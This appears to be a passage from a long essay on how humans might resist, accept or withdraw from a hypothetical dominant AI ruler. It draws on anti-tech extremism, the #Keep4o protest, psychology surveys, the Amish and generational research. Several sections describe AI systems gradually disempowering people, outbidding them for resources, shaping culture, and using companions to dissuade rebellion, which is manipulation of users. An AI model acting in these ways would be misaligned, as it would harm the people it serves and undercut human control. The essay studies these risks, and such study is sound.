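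Campaigners against AI did not support him. The head of the Future of Life Institute said that "violence and intimidation of any kind have no place" in the debate, the Associated Press reports. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the most advanced AI development, said he had no role in the group. He had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted some 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence. Members of another group, Stop AI, have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. A few months before the attack, that group alerted the police and OpenAI because it feared that an expelled co-founder might turn violent. No attack followed that warning. De Garis's escalation requires a movement that tolerates violent members, but these groups have disowned them or reported them to the police.

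Four days before the firebombing, somebody fired 13 bullets into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note opposing such projects. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* cites both cases but cautions that two incidents do not amount to a unified movement. Lubrano (2026), in *War Against Technology*, sees a "fragmented, but converging" trend of sabotage and terrorism in Europe and North America, including an anarchist cell's arson attack on a construction site in November 2025.

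Researchers call this anti-technology extremism. It has no single organisation or doctrine. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, describes it as a flexible framework that some anarchists, eco-extremists and eco-fascists have adopted. They see technology as one machine with humans as its cogs, and AI has become a major focus because it powerfully symbolises that machine. An analysis from ICCT, a counter-terrorism institute in The Hague, traces three long-standing fears: that technology will take people's livelihoods, cut them off from each other and from nature, or destroy humanity. The first two fears would mainly drive Jedlička's radicals, and the third would mainly drive de Garis's Terrans. ICCT links the third fear to a particularly violent strain of extremism.

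The underlying conditions may be getting worse. *Beyond Misuse*, an article in the journal CTC Sentinel that draws on Lubrano's account of the grievances, argues that AI is creating preconditions for political violence by disrupting work, authority and personal relationships, whether or not violent people use it. Experts interviewed in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) add that people can become desperate when they keep hearing that AI is inevitable. This message, which comes from the people promoting AI, again implies that the window for resisting it is closing.

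The label "extremist" can easily spread from bombers to everyone who shares one of their complaints. Jacobin's *Critics of AI Aren't Anti-Tech Extremists* (2026) objects that talk of extremism lumps together worries about water, jobs, surveillance and corporate power as obstacles to progress. The Lowy Institute's *When technology becomes target political violence* draws the line at violence. It counts PauseAI and Stop AI as lawful, and also mentions a group that wants to dismantle the whole technological system by legal means. Labelling lawful opponents as extremists could help create hostile camps, since a resident who is treated as a terrorist for opposing a data centre has less reason to trust hearings and elections. Tech Policy Press' *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* recommends that governments address the legitimate complaints and have the police look only for signs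 of violent intent.

### Users who fought for an AI

The best evidence of loyalists is the protest that followed a product update. On 6 and 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the standard model in ChatGPT and withdrew the older GPT-4o from most users. Within hours thousands of people were protesting under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the old model back as an option. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag on X between 6 and 14 August.

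About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% expressed dependence on it for work. These figures include the 6% that expressed both. Some users had named their chatbot and insisted it could not exist on any other model. Others wrote of grief or said the chatbot had helped them through depression. About 16% of the posts used the language of rights. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

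Lai found these demands for rights in 28% of posts that mentioned a loss of choice, against 15% of other posts. The share was 52% among the 31 posts with the most coercive language, such as "forced" or "imposed". The language of grief and friendship showed no such pattern. This looks like reactance, but the users were fighting to get back an AI that a company had taken away. Writers who expect people to resist AI assume that AI will be what takes away their freedom. People who tried to shut down a popular dominant AI might meet the same reaction on a much larger scale.

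The study can't show how many such people there are. The posts came from only 381 accounts, averaging about four posts each, over nine days on one platform, and people who post about a cause are usually its keenest supporters. Some may have exaggerated their feelings for an audience. More than half of the posts fitted none of Lai's categories of attachment or dependence. The finding about coercive language is based on 16 posts, and Lai treats it as suggestive and does not claim that the loss of choice caused the demands.

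These users were not loyal to AI in general either. Many of them disliked GPT-5, which OpenAI described as a better model. Attachment to a particular system could divide people in ways that neither de Garis nor Jedlička describes, with the devotees of one system opposed to those of another. People might even resist a dominant AI if it had replaced one they loved.

### What real division would look like

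An organised camp needs members who recognise each other, leaders who can direct them and an opposing group to blame. A few attacks and a consumer protest fall far short of two such camps. The man accused of attacking Altman's home and the users who mourned GPT-4o were both angry with OpenAI and had no quarrel with each other.

An early sign of hostile camps would be that a person's party, religion or region predicted their view of AI. Worry about AI currently crosses those lines. A more serious sign would be people refusing to hire, befriend or marry someone because of that person's view of AI. Pollsters already ask questions like these about political parties, and could ask them about AI long before any violence occurred.

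To form a camp, loyalists would have to defend more than the product they use or the salary they earn. It would be new for GPT-4o's admirers to march in defence of a data centre in somebody else's town, or for a union of AI workers to campaign against restrictions on a rival company. The closest thing to a loyalist camp now is the AI industry, which has money, lobbyists and friends in government but has so far gained support more by paying for it than by inspiring it.

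The reaction to attacks would be a better sign of approaching war than their number, because many causes have lone attackers without ever coming near civil war. Much stronger signs would be large organisations excusing an attack, supporters sheltering the attacker, or the other side retaliating instead of leaving the matter to the courts. De Garis's war would also need soldiers, so the clearest warning would be police or army units refusing orders because they had taken a side.

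## The view that most people will accept AI rule and a few will withdraw

Some writers expect little protest and no war. Jedlička cites Krook (2025), who predicts a "slow and irrevocable decline" of human autonomy, in which people hand decisions over to AI systems and never challenge them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account of how this could happen in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They regard it as a catastrophe to avoid and do not claim that people would like it.

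People could come to accept a dominant AI for any of four reasons. They may depend on AI too heavily to refuse it, live too comfortably to object, grow fond of AI companions, or persuade themselves that an order they cannot change is fair. Dependence alone would only make people put up with AI rule, since they can hate something they need. The other three could make them approve of it.

### Dependence and comfort

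Dependence on AI starts with competition, because a company that has people check every decision will be slower and have higher costs than a rival that lets AI decide. Managers may therefore give up control they would rather keep. People also stop learning skills that they expect machines to take over. If students avoid translation because they think it has no future, few translators will be left for anyone who wants to do without the machines. Kulveit and colleagues expect a similar dependence in social life, where a person who refuses to use AI loses touch with other people as more conversation, news and entertainment passes through it. Some parts of culture might become impossible to take part in without AI, much as most people now need a lawyer to deal with a court.

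In *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, the biophysicist Gregory Stock imagines an extreme case of dependence. An AI spends a century helping people to build it into their power supply, transport, farming and friendships, and then switches itself off. Within months 95% of the population is dead, because nobody remembers how to live without it. Stock does not expect this to happen, and the figure is fictional. But people who knew they would starve without an AI would have a strong reason to obey it, even if it never threatened them.

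Comfort would remove people's reasons to complain. In the milder of two economic futures that Kulveit and colleagues describe, human workers' share of national income falls towards zero, but people still live well on investments, redistribution or a universal basic income. The economy grows quickly by the usual measures, but AI systems make more and more of the decisions about what to produce, and growth gradually stops reflecting what people want. Since nobody is poorer, it is hard to see what would lead to mass protest.

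But money does not settle every grievance, and wounded pride of the kind Butler's scholar felt in *Erewhon* would remain. Comfort also raises expectations. James Davies argued in 1962 that revolutions are most likely when a long period of improvement ends in a sharp reversal, and a population used to plenty might react badly to its first shortage. Kulveit and colleagues think something worse could happen: AI systems might eventually outbid people for land and energy until many could not afford necessities. The time to object would have been earlier, while people were still comfortable and had little reason to.

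### Affection for AI companions

Kulveit and colleagues observe that most people cannot get unlimited patience and affection from other people, but that a company can build an AI that supplies both. Some people already have AI romantic partners or describe a chatbot as a close friend. Societies took decades to become wary of spam and addictive social media, but have had very little time to learn the risks of a charming artificial partner.

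People's affection for AI companions could support a dominant AI in three ways. If the same system ran the government and provided the companions, an attack on the government might also destroy someone's best friend. A companion could also talk a person out of rebelling, since it would have more information about that person's doubts than any police informer. And people with AI companions might get out of the habit of dealing with each other. Keene reports in *These rabbis are making a case against AI. Will anyone listen?* that at a meeting of strictly Orthodox Jewish leaders in New Jersey in January 2026, one rabbi warned that people who get used to a chatbot that tells them what they want to hear will not be able to handle friction in the real world. He was thinking of marriages, but organized resistance also requires a lot of patience with annoying people.

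This view is weakest in assuming that people who love an AI companion will accept an AI ruler. Patients can love a nurse and still despise the health ministry, and GPT-4o users' affection for the model led them to rebel against the company that controlled it. Companionship would therefore make people loyal to a dominant AI only if they saw the companion and the ruler as the same being, or feared they would lose the companion if they opposed the ruler.

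### Machines that make and carry culture

People judge a ruler by ideas they have picked up from their culture, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could take over the making and spreading of those ideas. They treat ideas, customs and stories as variants that compete to be copied. Until now, every variant has needed people to hold it and pass it on. This limits the harm a successful idea can do, because an ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear along with them. Printing presses and cameras changed how culture spread, but the limit remained because people still had to write the books and want to read them.

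AI can create a story, choose who sees it, summarise it and pass it on to other AI systems. Ideas that machines can easily process and repeat would then have an advantage, whether or not they benefited people. Kulveit and colleagues give an example from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot began to behave as a moody and sometimes hostile character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with Sydney, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies would then take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because models could easily reproduce it.

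The same process could favour acceptance without a propaganda campaign. If AI wrote most of the news, films and lessons, people would form their opinion of AI rule from material that AI had made and selected. But this material might also increase opposition, because it would draw on a long human tradition of stories with machines as villains, which many people enjoy. Kulveit and colleagues expect faster cultural change to produce more polarising political narratives, which would be more likely to divide people than to reconcile them to AI rule.

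The milder version of this future has been compared to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America. In some ways their cultures are more vibrant and expressive than ever. Modern tools help artists make more elaborate traditional work, digital media spread knowledge more widely, and ties between tribes have grown stronger. Yet these cultures remain marginal within the states that surround them. Human culture might likewise flourish under AI while people lose most of their influence over the direction of the wider culture.

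The comparison shows that a people can lose power without losing its creative life, but it is less helpful as evidence of acceptance. Many Indigenous nations still contest the terms on which they live, in court and through protest, and their art and ceremonies help people remember what they lost. A flourishing human culture under a dominant AI might also help people remember what they had lost.

### Justifying what cannot be changed

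The fourth mechanism, system justification, comes from psychology. In *The role of stereotyping in system-justification and the production of false consciousness*, Jost and Banaji (1994) proposed that people defend existing social arrangements even at a cost to themselves and their group. This would explain why members of a disadvantaged group sometimes share the low opinion that others have of them. Two familiar explanations of stereotypes, that people hold them to protect their opinion of themselves or of their group, do not account for this.

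In 2003 Jost and other colleagues derived a bolder prediction, now known as the status–legitimacy hypothesis. It holds that disadvantaged people will, at least under some conditions, see the system as *more* legitimate than privileged people do. The reasoning starts from the idea that people like to think well of themselves, their group and their society. Privileged people can do all three at once, but disadvantaged people face a conflict, because their society treats them badly and they help to keep it going by putting up with it. One way to relieve the discomfort is to decide that the society is fair after all. If the hypothesis were true, it would help a dominant AI, because every human would be in the lower position and the weakest might become the AI's keenest defenders.

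Large surveys do not support the prediction that disadvantaged people see the system as more legitimate than others do. In *Do the disadvantaged legitimize the social system?*, Brandt (2013) tested it on 151,794 people from two long-running American surveys and the World Values Survey. On average, disadvantaged people saw the system as less legitimate, or the difference was practically zero. Brandt also looked for the predicted pattern where the theory says the inner conflict should be strongest, such as in countries with more civil liberties, where people have more choice about putting up with the system. The evidence there was weak, absent or in the opposite direction.

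For *Subjective status and perceived legitimacy across countries* (2020), Brandt, Kuppens and colleagues then collected new data from 12,788 people in 30 countries. People who placed themselves higher in their society saw that society as more legitimate. The researchers tested whether eight other variables, including inequality, self-esteem and whether people thought the hierarchy was stable, changed this link. Some weakened it, but none reversed it.

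Valdes, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A cross-cultural test of competing hypotheses about system justification*, reached a similar result with 24,009 people in 42 countries. Satisfaction with life accounted for part of the link between feeling well placed and defending the system. People on both the left and the right also defended the system more when the party they favoured was in power. These results suggest that people approve of arrangements that suit them, which supports the argument from comfort and weakens the idea that the powerless will rally to their ruler.

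The surveys do not refute all of the theory. They tested only whether disadvantaged people accept a system more than privileged people do, so large numbers of disadvantaged people may still accept it. There is also evidence of less overt deference. *Moderators of intergroup evaluation in disadvantaged groups* covers 715,721 online participants in 14 countries and reports that members of disadvantaged groups showed a preference for the other group on Implicit Association Tests, which measure how quickly people pair a group with pleasant or unpleasant words. A preference on these tests is very different from a belief that the other group is entitled to rule.

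Researchers also dispute whether people have a separate need to defend the system. Rubin, Owuamalam and colleagues (2023), in *A social identity model of system attitudes (SIMSA)*, argue that two simpler needs are enough to explain why people support it, the need to see society accurately and the need to feel good about their own group. People may admit that another group is more successful because it plainly is. They may also support a system because they hope their group will rise within it. Under a dominant AI, the first reason would become stronger, since the AI really would be more capable than people. The second would nearly vanish, because humanity would have little hope of improving its position.

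Fear may explain some of what looks like justification. *Social position and economic system justification in Canada* hypothesizes that people stop believing in a system only when the risk of doing so is low enough. Privileged people can risk rebelling, while people whom the system could easily ruin may find it safer to believe in it. This remains a hypothesis, but it would matter a good deal under a ruler that could cut off anyone's income.

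### Restrictions that are certain

The most useful evidence for the fourth mechanism comes from experiments on how people react to losing a freedom. They may value the freedom more (reactance) or decide they never much wanted it (rationalisation). Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, suspected that the response depends on whether the restriction is certain.

In one experiment, 76 students read that experts thought lower speed limits would make cities safer. Some read only that. Others also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the change would definitely happen. A third group read that it would happen if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Compared with students who read only the experts' view, those who thought the change was certain liked the lower limits more, and those who thought it was merely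 likely tended to like them less. Both effects came from students who drove often and so had something to lose.

A second study asked 258 Americans about a ban on using a phone while driving and found the same split. People facing a certain ban said that using a phone while driving mattered less to them, while people facing a probable ban said it mattered more. Neither happened when the ban applied to India. A small chance of escaping the ban made people resist as much as a reasonable chance did.

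This could help explain why people might fight a dominant AI before it arrives and then accept it afterwards. While the outcome is still open, each new restriction provokes them. Once they believe that nobody can reverse it, they may start to find reasons why it is for the best. If so, the constant talk of AI as inevitable could calm many people, though it may drive a few others to desperation.

People might also overlook a restriction. In *Response to restrictive policies*, Laurin, Kay and colleagues (2013) found that participants reacted favourably to restrictive policies when nothing drew their attention to the restriction, or when they noticed it but had too much else to think about. This finding fits a gradual loss of control to AI better than an open seizure of power.

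Applying findings about speed limits to AI rule is a very large extrapolation. The samples were small, the participants spent only a short time online, and each restriction came with a sensible safety argument that made it easy to accept. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons expect some restrictions to be too sudden or abhorrent for anyone to rationalise, such as a government announcing that it would arrange all marriages. Writing during the Arab uprisings, they also suggested that people who had put up with a regime because they thought it was permanent might turn on it after seeing a similar one fall. People ruled by a single dominant AI with no rivals would have no similar regime to see fall.

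### Chess and Go after the machines won

Chess and Go players have lived with superior machines for years. IBM's Deep Blue beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the greatest Go players, four games to one.

Lee retired in November 2019, aged 36. He said that even if he became the best player in the world, there was now an entity that nobody could defeat. Most of his colleagues kept playing. Chess has grown enormously since Deep Blue, so losing to machines didn't put people off the game. The website Chess.com passed 100 million registered members in December 2022, though many of those accounts are presumably dormant. The pandemic and a popular television series, *The Queen's Gambit*, account for some of the growth, and machines may have had little to do with it.

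Go players also learned from the programs. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves made by professionals between 1950 and 2021, using a superhuman program to help judge them. Players' decisions improved after such programs appeared, and the improvement coincided with more moves that nobody had played before. The researchers say only that AI *may* have caused this, because they compared periods of history and other things changed too. The result still counts against the idea that people who know they are inferior will stop trying. However, because a program helped judge the moves, a "better" move partly means one that the program rates highly.

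The games show how superior machines can affect people's pride. Lee's reaction fits Turing's guess that such machines would hurt intellectuals most, since being the best was a large part of why Lee played. An amateur who was never going to beat Kasparov loses nothing when a computer does.

Chess and Go are much weaker evidence about obedience. AlphaGo had no power over Lee once the game ended, and he was free to walk away. People also still make the rules. Chess organisers ban computer help during games, punish cheating and hold championships for humans only. Human chess survives because people can keep stronger machines out of it. Under a dominant AI, people could keep an activity for themselves only if the AI allowed it.

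### How the Amish decide

Some people would rather withdraw than adapt. The best-known example is the Amish, a Christian group that has refused much of modern technology for generations and still travels by horse and buggy. Each church district, a congregation of 20 to 40 households, decides for itself which technologies to allow. In *How to Navigate New Tech Like the Amish*, Neufeld describes district councils that examine an invention before the community votes on it.

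The Amish often wait to see how a new device affects everyone else. "The Amish use us as an experiment," the researcher Jameson Wetmore said in an interview quoted by UnHerd. Then they ask what the device would do to their community. Ems's *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, which draws on three years of research among them, describes one such case. About 100 construction crews left a settlement every day and needed to make calls from the road. Many members had bought mobile phones, but several ministers feared that private texting would lead to affairs and that smartphones would bring in pornography. The settlement adopted the "black-box phone", a landline telephone attached to a box that connects it to the mobile network. It runs off a vehicle's cigarette lighter, the crew shares it, and everyone nearby can hear the call. It can't send texts or reach the internet,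 and it is deliberately awkward to carry.

Members do not always follow the rules. Ems met many people who owned a mobile phone although their church forbade it, and a minister who had a smartphone and a Facebook account. Leaders rely heavily on conversation and try to teach young people both the restrictions and the reasons for them.

AI is now going through the same process. Some Amish businessmen in Holmes County, Ohio, use ChatGPT, mostly at work, for emails, contracts and spreadsheets. Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* describes a young man whose church bans smartphones and who rang a ChatGPT telephone number from his flip phone to research an excavating machine. A local historian estimates that fewer than half of the county's Amish are online and that fewer than 10% of those have tried AI, which would be at most about 2,000 people. But businesses are under clear pressure to use newer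 technology. Harrison Dupré's *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT* quotes the owner of a metalworking company with about 30 staff, who said that if he had to rely on a fax machine and voicemail, "I'd have to shut my doors".

Strictly Orthodox, or Haredi, Jewish communities face similar pressure. In 2012 some 40,000 Haredi men filled a New York baseball stadium to hear rabbis condemn the internet. The communities originally wanted a total ban but settled for filters, and they have since come to depend on online trade for their livelihood, Keene reports. The leaders who met in New Jersey in January 2026 planned a day of fasting against AI, though people there admit that online businesses will not be able to avoid using AI. The Gur Hasidic dynasty has gone further and forbidden its followers to talk to AI at all, even for work, according to Israel National News. Bans can be hard to enforce. *The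 Haredim's New, Liberal Friend* (Spiriton, 2026) reports that AI has already spread into Israel's Haredi society and that the rabbis think they started fighting it far too late.

### Children who stay

A community that withdraws will last only if its children want to remain. The Young Center's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that at least 85% of Amish children join the church as young adults. Amish families average five or more children. If a couple has five children and 85% of them join, just over four Amish adults replace two, so the population can double in a generation with hardly any converts.

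There were about 421,200 Amish people in North America in June 2026, up 32% from 318,390 in 2017. They founded 43 settlements in the past year and closed none. The Young Center says their population doubles about every 20 years. At the average growth rate since 2017, doubling would take about 22 years, and at the latest annual increase of 10,245 people, it would take 28. Growth may therefore be slowing, although one year's estimate is weak evidence. The Amish are still only about one in 900 people in the United States and Canada.

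This is the clearest sign that refusal can pass from parents to children in a technological society. The Amish stay together partly for the same reasons that might lead most people to accept AI. They depend on one another and love people who would be hurt if they left. Ems notes that Amish children get relatively little formal education and that being shunned after expulsion from the church can be devastating. Both make it harder to start again outside, so a high retention rate does not prove that everyone who stays is content.

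### Whether an enclave could survive

The Amish live as they do partly because governments let them. In 1961 American tax officials seized three horses from an Amish farmer, Valentine Byler, who had refused on religious grounds to pay Social Security tax. The seizure caused a public outcry, and in 1965 Congress exempted self-employed Amish people from the tax. In 1972 the Supreme Court ruled that Wisconsin could not force Amish parents to keep their children in school after the eighth grade.

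A group like the Amish needs its own discipline as well as a ruler that leaves it alone, and it helps to have somewhere else to go. Their Anabaptist ancestors survived severe persecution in Europe, largely by moving to places where rulers were less hostile. The Young Center still lists suitable governments among the things Amish families look for when they found a settlement. The Amish who stayed in Europe later lived in safety, but they gradually merged with other churches and disappeared as a separate group. The last European congregation merged in 1937.

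A dominant AI could take away most of these protections. If it ruled everywhere, a minority could not move to a more tolerant country, and no court or legislature could overrule the AI to protect them. It could also ruin an enclave without meaning to. The Amish buy farmland at market prices and sell furniture and building work to their neighbours, so they would suffer if AI companies outbid them for land or if robots' work sold for less than theirs.

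On the other hand, an AI might have little reason to bother people who withdrew. They would use almost none of its resources, and it might find it useful to let discontented people leave quietly. It could have more reason to interfere as an enclave grew. If the Amish kept doubling every 22 years, there would be more than 200 million of them in two centuries. They would almost certainly run short of land first, but a ruler that expected to last for centuries might consider their growth early. The Amish also refuse to fight and mostly keep out of politics, so no modern government has had cause to fear them. An AI would find it much harder to ignore a group that withdrew to teach its children that AI rule should one day end.

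## Whether younger generations accept new technology or turn against it

Children born under a dominant AI would have nothing to compare it with, because nobody around them would live any other way. Amish teenagers who join the church, by contrast, have seen cars and smartphones all their lives and know roughly what they are giving up. One prediction is that children with no such comparison would accept AI rule as normal. Another is that a generation that goes through a shared shock in its youth will form its own politics and keep them for life. Today's teenagers and young adults are the first to meet capable AI at school and in their first jobs, so their opinions give some indication of whether younger generations might accept it or turn against it.

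### Taking the present as normal

In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described a mistake in his field. Each generation of scientists treated the fish stocks at the start of their careers as the natural level and measured later losses against it. Stocks were lower when the next generation started work, so their baseline was lower too. Pauly called this the shifting baseline syndrome. A sea could lose most of its fish over a century while each generation saw only a moderate decline.

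In a study published in 2005, Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues looked for the same thing among 108 fishers of three age groups in Mexico's Gulf of California. The oldest fishers named about five times as many depleted species as the youngest, and some had caught 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day as the youngest had on theirs. Few of the young fishers realised that large fish had ever been common, even though they worked alongside people who had caught them.

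People could lose track of their political power in the same way, especially under gradual disempowerment. Someone who remembers ministers setting the budget would count it as a loss when an AI system took over the job, but someone born ten years later would count only the losses that came after. This could happen without anyone persuading the young or hiding the past from them.

The conditions people grow up in affect what they notice as a loss, but they can hate their situation without having known a better one. Nat Turner, who led a slave rebellion in Virginia in 1831, was born into slavery. However, he could see free people every day, and under a dominant AI no human would be free in the way they were.

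East Germany is a closer case of people growing up under an order they did not choose. The economists Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln reported in 2007 that, after reunification, East Germans still wanted more support from the state than West Germans did. They estimated that the difference would take one to two generations to disappear. But many of these East Germans had helped bring down their government in 1989. Growing up under a dominant AI might likewise teach people to expect an AI to provide for them without making them loyal to the particular AI in charge.

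Acceptance could also spread through cohort replacement, as people who remember the old order die. Ryder (1985), in *The Cohort as a Concept in the Study of Social Change*, first published in 1965, calls this turnover "demographic metabolism". A society outlives its members by taking in a new cohort every year. Ryder thought these newcomers could threaten a society's stability but also give it a chance to transform. Cohort replacement would therefore increase acceptance of a dominant AI only if the newcomers viewed it more favorably than the people they replaced.

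### Forming a politics in youth

The sociologist Karl Mannheim gave the best-known account of how a cohort comes to think differently from its elders. In *The Problem of Generations*, Mannheim (1928) imagines a society in which one generation lives for ever and no other follows it. Its basic attitudes would probably never change, because nobody would come to them new. In real societies, newcomers keep arriving and make "fresh contact" with what their elders have built. They lose some of it, but they can also drop things their elders took for granted.

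Mannheim thought that early impressions form a person's natural view of the world, and that later experiences take their meaning from it. Even someone who spends a lifetime fighting their childhood beliefs is still influenced by them. Children absorb most of these beliefs without being deliberately taught. At around 17 they begin to question things for themselves, and they take on the problems of that time as their own. A 50-year-old who meets the same problems fits them into a framework they already have.

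People need a shared experience as well as a similar age to form a political generation. Mannheim points out that young people in Prussia and China around 1800 had no common experience, and that peasants' sons in remote German districts had little in common with young townspeople until the wars against Napoleon drew in all classes. Even people who share an experience may respond to it in opposite ways. Some young Germans of that time became romantic conservatives and others became liberals, and Mannheim calls such groups "generation units". The arrival of a dominant AI might divide the young in the same way, with some wanting it gone and others building their lives around it.

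These units start with people who know each other. Mannheim traces the ideas of modern German conservatism to one club, the Christlich-deutsche Tischgesellschaft (Christian-German Table Society). Its ideas could spread to strangers because they expressed what many people of the same age had experienced. A cohort with a grievance but no close groups like this might never develop its own politics.

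Mannheim expected faster social change to produce distinct generations more often, because people can no longer adjust their habits little by little. But he thought that if change were too fast, age groups would follow each other so closely that none would have time to work out its own outlook, and each would attach itself to an older or younger group that had one. AI may be changing at that pace. Students who graduated in the summer of 2022 wrote their essays before ChatGPT existed. Those who graduated four years later had used chatbots throughout university and were entering a job market that included AI agents.

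Mannheim calls it a mistake to assume that youth is progressive, although he is often cited for the idea that the young rebel. Some of his argument supports the shifting baseline. He writes that an enemy who shaped the parents' whole outlook may be "simply non-existent" for their children. He also distinguishes memories people acquire themselves from those they take over from others, and thinks only the first kind lasts. If he is right, people who had only heard about self-government from their grandparents might not care enough to fight for it.

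Both predictions could therefore come true, for different cohorts. If Mannheim is right, people who were about 17 when an AI took power would be the most likely to oppose it for life, while their grandchildren would be the most likely not to understand why anyone had objected.

### Age, period and cohort

Researchers who compare the young with the old have to separate three influences. An age effect comes from people's stage of life, such as looking for a first job or having children. A period effect comes from events that affect everyone at about the same time, such as a war or the arrival of a new technology. A cohort effect is a lasting difference between people born at different times.

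Suppose a survey finds that 70% of 20-year-olds would accept AI rule and 40% of 60-year-olds would. If this is a cohort effect, the 20-year-olds will still be at 70% in forty years, and acceptance will have spread as they replaced their elders. If it is an age effect, they will fall to 40% as they age, the next 20-year-olds will start at 70%, and overall acceptance will stay the same. A single survey fits both explanations. It also cannot detect a period effect, a change that affects all ages at once, because everyone answers in the same year.

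Repeating the survey lets researchers check whether people born in 2006 think the same at 30 as they did at 20. But if their acceptance has fallen by ten points, the cause could be their age or something that happened in the meantime.

The reason is arithmetical. A person's birth year equals the survey year minus their age. Suppose acceptance changes by *a* points for each year of age, *p* points for each calendar year and *c* points for each later year of birth. Now add any number *k* to both *a* and *c*, and subtract *k* from *p*. The predicted acceptance changes by

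*k* × (age − survey year + birth year),

which is always zero. Infinitely many combinations of the three effects therefore fit the same results equally well, however many surveys there are.

The difficulty applies to steady trends. If people of every age suddenly became angrier in one year, a period effect would be the obvious explanation. Researchers can also compare places that an event affected with places it didn't, because people of the same age in the same year will then have had different experiences.

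### How fast new cohorts can change opinion

If a share *r* of adults is replaced each year, and nobody changes their mind, then

yearly change in acceptance = *r* × (acceptance among new adults − acceptance among those who die).

In a population of constant size where people spend about 60 years as adults, *r*, the share of adults replaced each year, is one sixtieth, or about 1.7%. If 70% of new adults accept AI rule and 40% of those who die accepted it, acceptance rises by 0.017 × 30, or about 0.5 percentage points a year. At that rate, a country where 40% of adults accepted AI rule would need about 20 years to reach 50%.

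If the young are more hostile than the old, acceptance falls instead of rising. For example, if 40% of new adults and 70% of those who die accept the ruler, it loses half a percentage point of support a year and will do worse the longer it waits. In both cases the change eventually slows, because the views of the people who die become more like those of the people who replace them.

Longer lives would also slow generational replacement. Mannheim recalls that the French philosopher Auguste Comte thought social progress would slow if people lived longer, because the old would hold it back for more years. If a dominant AI's medicine doubled adult life to 120 years, replacement would run at half the speed, and people who remembered being free of the AI would be around for longer.

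People born under a dominant AI would make up half of all adults about 47 years after the takeover. None of them would be adults for the first 18 years, and after that their share of the adult population would grow by 1.7 percentage points a year.

AI is changing far faster than this. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements by the AI evaluator METR of models' "time horizon", the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. On METR's largely software tasks, the time horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 the best public models reached up to 27 hours on newer and harder tasks. Over those 20 months, generational replacement at the rate in the example would have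 moved public opinion by less than one point.

METR's measure does not show when, or whether, an AI could become dominant. But if one did within the next decade or two, most of the adults who faced it would be already alive and have an opinion. Whether they resisted would depend mainly on whether they changed their minds. Cohort replacement would matter much more afterwards, when the AI could wait decades for younger generations to replace older ones.

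### The internet and social media

Young people were quicker than older people to adopt earlier digital technologies. According to the Pew Research Center, 70% of Americans aged 18 to 29 used the internet in 2000, compared with 14% of those aged 65 and over. By 2021, the figures were 99% and 75%.

Much of the increase in internet use among older people came from existing users turning 65. Most people over 65 in 2021 were between 44 and 64 in 2000, when about half of that age group was already online. If nobody had changed their habits after 2000, internet use among the over-65s would still have risen from 14% to a little under half. The rest of the increase came from people who went online later in life, often because banks, shops and government offices had moved their services online.

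Young people may use a technology heavily without coming to approve of it. Pew found that 48% of American teenagers surveyed in 2024 thought social media had a mostly negative effect on people their age, up from 32% in 2022, though only 14% thought it had a mostly negative effect on themselves. These teenagers had grown up with social media and nearly all of them used it, so the shifting baseline predicted their behaviour fairly well, but it didn't predict their opinion of social media.

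### Young Americans in 2026

Young Americans soured on AI within a few years, although it had seemed likely to follow the same path. Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) covers people aged 14 to 29, usually called Gen Z. Gallup surveyed 1,572 of them online between 24 February and 4 March 2026, according to the Walton Family Foundation's *Gen Z Resentment Toward AI Grows as Adoption Stagnates* (2026). The foundation paid for the survey with GSV Ventures, which invests in education technology and probably did not want these results.

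According to Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026), the share of Gen Z respondents who said AI made them angry rose from 22% in 2025 to 31% in 2026. Over the same period, excitement fell from 36% to 22% and hopefulness from 27% to 18%, while anxiety stayed at about 42%. Curiosity was the most common feeling, at 49%.

About 51% of respondents used AI at least weekly, which the foundation describes as a four-point rise and Gallup as essentially unchanged. Gallup's description is safer because the survey's margin of error is 3.6 points, and if the 2025 survey was about as precise, chance alone could produce a five-point difference between the two surveys. The changes in anger, excitement and hopefulness are all larger than five points.

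People who used AI more felt better about it. Among daily users, 18% were angry about AI and 44% were excited, compared with 59% and 4% among people who never used it. Those who never used AI were only 19% of the sample but more than a third of everyone who was angry. The survey cannot show whether using AI makes people like it more or people who dislike AI avoid it. Even daily users became less positive over the year, as their excitement fell by 18 points and their hopefulness by 11, though their anger did not change significantly.

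Gallup's respondents also became less convinced that AI is useful. The share who agreed that it helps people finish work faster fell by ten points to 56%, and the share who thought it speeds up learning fell by seven points to 46%. Fewer than 20% would choose AI over a person for tutoring, financial advice or customer service, according to the Walton Family Foundation. For these everyday services, respondents could still choose a person, which might not be possible under a dominant AI.

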